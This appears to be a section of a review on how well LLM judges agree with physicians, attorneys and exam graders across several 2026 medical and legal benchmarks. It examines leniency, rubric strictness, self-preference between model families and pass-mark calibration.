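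A judge's low agreement with physicians on a criterion can reflect disagreement among the physicians themselves. In Med Evidence Bench, the judge was weakest on applying evidence to the patient, with a kappa of 0.697, but individual physicians ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Wu and colleagues also asked their physicians whether they preferred the specialist's reply or the machine's when the two agreed. On the 11 such cases, Fleiss' kappa was −0.12, slightly worse than chance, so the physicians had hardly any shared preference for a judge to match.

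The study by Williams and colleagues compared LLM judges with clinicians on each of eleven criteria separately. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of five judges, was equivalent to the clinicians on four criteria. Juries of several models were equivalent on only one more. A team could use these separate results to automate the four criteria and leave the other seven to clinicians, which a single average over all eleven would not allow.

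The largest panel, with more than 400 physicians, was in a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues. According to Collaco and colleagues, the automated judges in that study were "directionally aligned" with the physicians but missed some of the clinical context. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite the same study as evidence of substantial differences between physicians' and AI ratings. Both descriptions can be true, because a judge can rank answers in roughly the right order and still give many of them the wrong score. In the point-of-care study by Feng and colleagues, though, even the ranking was often wrong.

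### Whether judges are too lenient on safety

*SycoEval-EM* has the clearest evidence of leniency. Its panel of judges also decided whether a model refused the patient's request appropriately. The panel judged the refusal appropriate in 53 of 95 conversations, compared with 47 and 42 for the two physicians. The published p-values imply that the panel was more lenient in all 6 of its disagreements with one physician and all 11 with the other. The kappas of 0.874 and 0.771 don't show the direction of these disagreements.

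Majority voting made the panel worse at detecting a third kind of response, in which the model avoids the issue. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 7.4% of conversations this way, within the range of the two physicians' rates. The other two judges, GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast, never used the label, so they outvoted Gemini every time and the panel reported no such responses.

The judge in the record-summary study was also lenient, and so was the consultation judge, if its counts are what its F1 suggests. In Afrasyab's study of health conversations with missing information, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians. But Williams and colleagues found GPT-5 consistently too critical and a Gemini model too lenient on the same task. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o underestimated risk about as often as it overestimated it (61 and 53 comparisons with individual clinicians).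 DeLucia and colleagues could move a judge from flagging almost nothing to flagging most answers by changing its prompt.

A judge can be unsafe even if it wrongly rejects about as many replies as it wrongly accepts. The Mayo Clinic judge rejected 50 good replies and accepted 35 bad ones, so it was slightly too strict overall. But because there were far more good replies than bad ones, it got 10% of the bad replies wrong and 5% of the good ones.

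That judge could still save physicians a lot of work. If they read only the 372 replies it rejected, 29% of the total, they would find 322 of the 357 bad ones. The other 35 would be among the 913 replies it accepted, or about one in 26 of those.

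## What validation studies in law found

In law, LLM judges seem to agree with lawyers about as closely as lawyers agree with one another, but the studies are small. The validation study with the most item-level verdicts had 341, from only 15 questions. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. Each legal system has its own rules and way of marking, so a good result in one country is weak evidence that a judge will do well in another.

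### Checking legal research against a rubric

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 413 questions about American law. Practising attorneys wrote each question, its reference answer and a yes/no rubric, typically with nine items. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every item and all its citations are valid. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly.

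An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each rubric item. To choose the judge, the study had three attorneys and three candidate LLMs grade 341 items from 45 answers to 15 questions, and it used the attorneys' majority grade as the expert reference. The published percentages imply that the attorneys considered 231 items met and 110 unmet.

| Judge | Kappa | Unmet items passed (of 110) | Met items failed (of 231) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
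|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 19 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.726 | 10 | 33 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 11 | 35 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

All three LLM judges beat the human baseline of 83.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.644, but the paper describes that baseline in two ways. According to the text, it measures agreement between an attorney and the majority, which would give the attorneys an unfair advantage because each attorney's own vote helped form that majority. According to the caption of the results table, it measures agreement between two attorneys. In that case the LLM judges would have had the advantage, because they were compared with the majority vote, which is less noisy than a single attorney's.

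The caption is probably right, because under the other reading two attorneys would have agreed on only about 67% of items. If pairs agreed on 83.4%, an attorney matched the majority about 92% of the time, more often than any of the judges did, though the attorney's own vote inflates that figure. A fairer comparison is how often a judge agreed with individual attorneys. For GPT-5.4, that must have been between 79% and 87.5% of items on average, depending on how many of its mistakes were on items that the attorneys disagreed about. The attorneys' 83.4% agreement with each other is in the middle of that range, so GPT-5.4 may be about as good as an attorney at this task, but the study doesn't show that it is better.

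The small number of questions adds uncertainty, because each had about 23 items and a judge that misinterprets a question may score several of them incorrectly. If the correlation between items on the same question is 0.05, the 341 items are equivalent to about 163 independent ones, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's kappa runs from about 0.60 to 0.83. If the correlation is 0.20, they are equivalent to only 64, and the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.90. The differences between the three judges' kappas are far too small to show which is best.

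### When every item must pass

Gemini had the highest kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, close to the attorneys' 67.7%, while Gemini passed 61.0%.

A judge's errors can balance out on single items but not when an answer has to meet all nine, because one mistake on any item is enough to fail an answer that truly meets them all. If the judge's mistakes were independent, GPT-5.4 would pass 37% of such answers (0.896⁹) and Gemini 25%. An answer that misses one item passes only if the judge gets that item wrong and the other eight right, which would happen 7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 3% with Gemini. Both judges would be much too strict, but GPT-5.4 less so, which makes it a reasonable choice for estimating how often agents succeed. A law firm that wanted to stop incomplete answers from reaching clients might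 prefer Gemini.

The judge did much better than this calculation suggests, presumably because its mistakes were concentrated in a few answers. Its overall verdict matched the attorneys' majority on 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%), compared with a human baseline of 87.9%. The 95% interval for the judge runs from 74% to 94%, and the study doesn't report whether the judge was too lenient or too strict in the six mismatches. If it erred the same way in all six, its pass rate on the 45 answers would be off by 13 points. The top three agents are less than five points apart, and the published standard errors don't include the judge's mistakes.

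The agent in second place was GPT-5.5, from the same developer as the judge. Each judge agreed with the attorneys least on answers from its own developer's models. Drozdov and colleagues rule out family bias on this basis, but a judge that was too generous to its own family would pass more unmet items, which would also lower its agreement with the attorneys. To test for bias, the study would need to report separately, for each family, how often the judge passed unmet items and how often it failed met ones.

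### Checking whether a source supports a claim

A legal answer can reach the right conclusion but cite a source that doesn't support it. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and uses an LLM judge to check each claim against the source it cites. A second judge, which decides whether the answer's conclusion is right, agreed closely with two human annotators (correlation 0.846, weighted kappa 0.845).

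The annotators were "law-trained" collaborators on the project, which could mean law students or practising lawyers, so these figures aren't evidence of agreement with practising lawyers. The study acknowledges that the annotators weren't independent and may have shared the research team's expectations.

The same two people labelled 148 claims to test the judge that checks sources. They agreed on 131, and the study used only those. The judge flagged 87.5% of the poorly supported claims, and 80.2% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.84. The only plausible counts that fit these rates are 96 claims flagged, 77 of them correctly, and 11 poorly supported claims missed.

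That F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because 88 of the 131 claims were poorly supported, so a program that flagged every claim would score 0.80. Of the 35 claims the judge cleared, 11 (31%) were poorly supported.

Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims from the judge's four verdicts, three of which count as a warning. In normal use, the judge might clear far more claims than it flags. If it cleared 80% of them and its verdicts were as reliable as in the sample, it would find only about 39% of the poorly supported claims, compared with 87.5% in the sample. The judge was also poor at identifying what was wrong with a claim, with a kappa of only 0.275 against the annotators on the four separate verdicts.

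Validating an LLM judge against people without legal training could hide even more mistakes, because many legal errors aren't visible in the text of an answer. In *Legal Research Bench*, 66 of the 413 questions depend on whether a rule is still good law. Suppose 20 of 100 answers rely on a case that a higher court has overturned. A layperson and the LLM judge might both accept all 100, since the case exists and supports the claim. They would then agree on every answer, but a lawyer would reject 20 of them.

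### Grading whole exam solutions in German law

Grading a whole essay is harder for an LLM judge. In a German law exam, students identify the legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score such solutions on ten criteria, for up to 100 points in total, with 50 needed to pass.

The judge's validation set contained 45 solutions to 15 cases, with three solutions per case: one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who wrote it. The intervals in the table are approximate and based on the sample sizes.

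| | Written by people, with or without AI (30) | Written by models (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reviewers' average (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.55–0.88) | 0.64 (0.19–0.87) |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average error, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Alt-test wins, out of five reviewers | 3 (passes) | 0 (fails) |

The results on model-written solutions matter more because the benchmark exists to grade models. The kappa of 0.40 corresponds to only 10 or 11 matching verdicts out of 15. The reviewers were slightly more consistent on these solutions than on the full set (ICC of 0.69 for a single reviewer, compared with 0.63), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low kappa.

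Still, the judge may not be worse at grading models, because the intervals for the two correlations overlap widely and the failed alt-test is very weak evidence.

Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions. To pass, the judge had to beat at least three of the five reviewers. Beating a reviewer who had graded nine solutions meant coming closer than that reviewer to the other reviewers' scores on at least seven of the nine. A judge as good as the reviewer would do this only about 9% of the time, and it had to do so against at least three reviewers. With fifteen solutions, the judge was therefore likely to pass only if it was much better than the people it was meant to replace.

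The judge was closer in 18 of 45 comparisons. Ten of its 27 losses were to one reviewer. Against the other four, it was closer in 17 of 34 comparisons. These results are consistent with a judge that is as good as most of the reviewers, but also with one that is clearly worse.

The judge's pass on human-written solutions is also uncertain. It won against 60% of reviewers, with a 95% interval from 15% to 95%. Nagl and colleagues say their samples are too small and call the result promising, not established.

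The *BenGER* data also contain a sign of self-preference that the study's analysis doesn't detect. As a judge, GPT-5.4-mini gave its own solutions an average of 58.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 58.9. Five other judges scored the same solutions, and all five put Sonnet 4.6 ahead by 12 to 25 points. They also all rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions above GPT-5.4-mini's, whereas GPT-5.4-mini rated its own higher. Nagl and colleagues argue that any such bias is limited, partly because the other judges' rankings of the 12 systems correlate with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. But the systems' average scores range from 38 to 69 points, so the correlation can stay high even if one system in the middle is ranked several places too high.

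### Where the pass mark falls

LLM judges that rank systems almost identically can still pass different numbers of solutions. The six judges graded nearly the same 180 model-written solutions using the same 50-point pass mark.

| Judge | Solutions passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% |

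Subtracting the average amount by which a judge overscores helps only if that amount is the same for every kind of solution. Gemini scored human-written solutions about 7 points higher than the reviewers did, but model-written ones 18 points higher. If a team calibrated Gemini on student exams, its scores for model-written solutions would still be about 11 points too high.

Human graders also disagree with each other. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on the official scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and a student needs 4 points to pass. A validation study for a judge that decides who passes should therefore include many solutions near the pass mark, each graded by several people.

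### Beating experts who disagree

The strongest evidence in law that LLM judges can replace an expert comes from *LEXam*, which compared an ensemble of judges with three legal experts on 50 answers to exam questions from the University of Zurich. The ensemble beat all three experts with no margin allowed in its favor. When each expert was left out in turn, the ensemble's score was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers.

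The experts' scores differed by about two points on a ten-point scale, and their weighted kappa averaged 0.49. With that much disagreement, a judge can beat an expert partly by avoiding extreme scores, because a moderate score is often closer to the average of two experts than a third expert's score is. The result is therefore good evidence that the ensemble can predict a panel's average, but weaker evidence that it understands the law as well as an expert does. The researchers also tried several models and ensembles on these answers, and if they used the results to choose the final ensemble, its winning margin is probably a little too high.

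The ensemble takes the lowest of three scores, from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, partly to limit family bias. A judge that overrates models from its own family can't raise the final score if another judge gives a lower one.

But taking the lowest score has side effects. If each of three judges makes independent random errors of about one point, the lowest score will be 0.85 points too low on average. If one judge is so generous to its own family that its score is never the lowest, only the other two judges affect that family's result, and the lowest of two scores is only 0.56 points too low on average. The favoured family therefore keeps an advantage of about 0.3 points, which is much smaller than the bias of a very generous single judge but could still matter between two close models.

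### When the rules allow two marks

Lawyers sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, along with the same official grading rules and reference answers. Agreement among the examiners, measured by alpha, was only 0.36, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three leading LLM judges.

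Three answers to one question account for nearly all of the judges' apparent much higher reliability compared with the examiners. Each answer reached the right conclusion without citing section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception that decides the case. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. Under the official rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but they don't specify which range applies when a decisive citation is missing. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

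None of the 26 judges consistently marked like the strict examiner. Sixteen gave average scores within the other examiners' range of 6 to 8, and most of the rest were close to it. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner's marks, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5.

A jury of these models would pass the answer comfortably, with no sign that a qualified examiner might fail it. Validation against the majority wouldn't reveal this either, because it would count the strict reading as an error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues see this as a general weakness of LLM judges, but the evidence is one examiner's view of three answers. Other examiners might share that view, or it might be a personal habit.

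Whoever runs the grading should decide whether a missing citation makes an answer fail, and write this into the criterion before validating an LLM judge. *Legal Research Bench* avoids much of the problem by including only questions whose answers are objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Its agreement figures therefore don't apply to contested areas of law, where a lawyer's judgement may be most valuable.

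### One judge in two legal systems

In the German study, GPT-5.4-mini was one of only two judges out of six to pass the alt-test on human-written solutions. But in the Thai study, its correlations with the three examiners were −0.28, −0.21 and 0.28. It tended to give high marks whenever the conclusion was right, even when it labelled the reasoning wrong or incomplete in its own explanation.

Fifteen answers give only rough correlations, and a single examiner is a noisier standard than the average of three reviewers. But Claude Opus 4.6 had correlations of 0.59 to 0.74 with the same examiners on the same answers, so the task was feasible. The two studies differ in language, law, grading rules and prompt, and any of these could explain their different results.

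A reference answer helps an LLM judge with unfamiliar law, but the judge then depends on it. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the reference answers from the three leading judges, agreement among them fell from an alpha of 0.77 to 0.47. A legal team that moves a judge to another jurisdiction therefore needs local lawyers to provide reference answers and grading rules, and to grade a new validation set.
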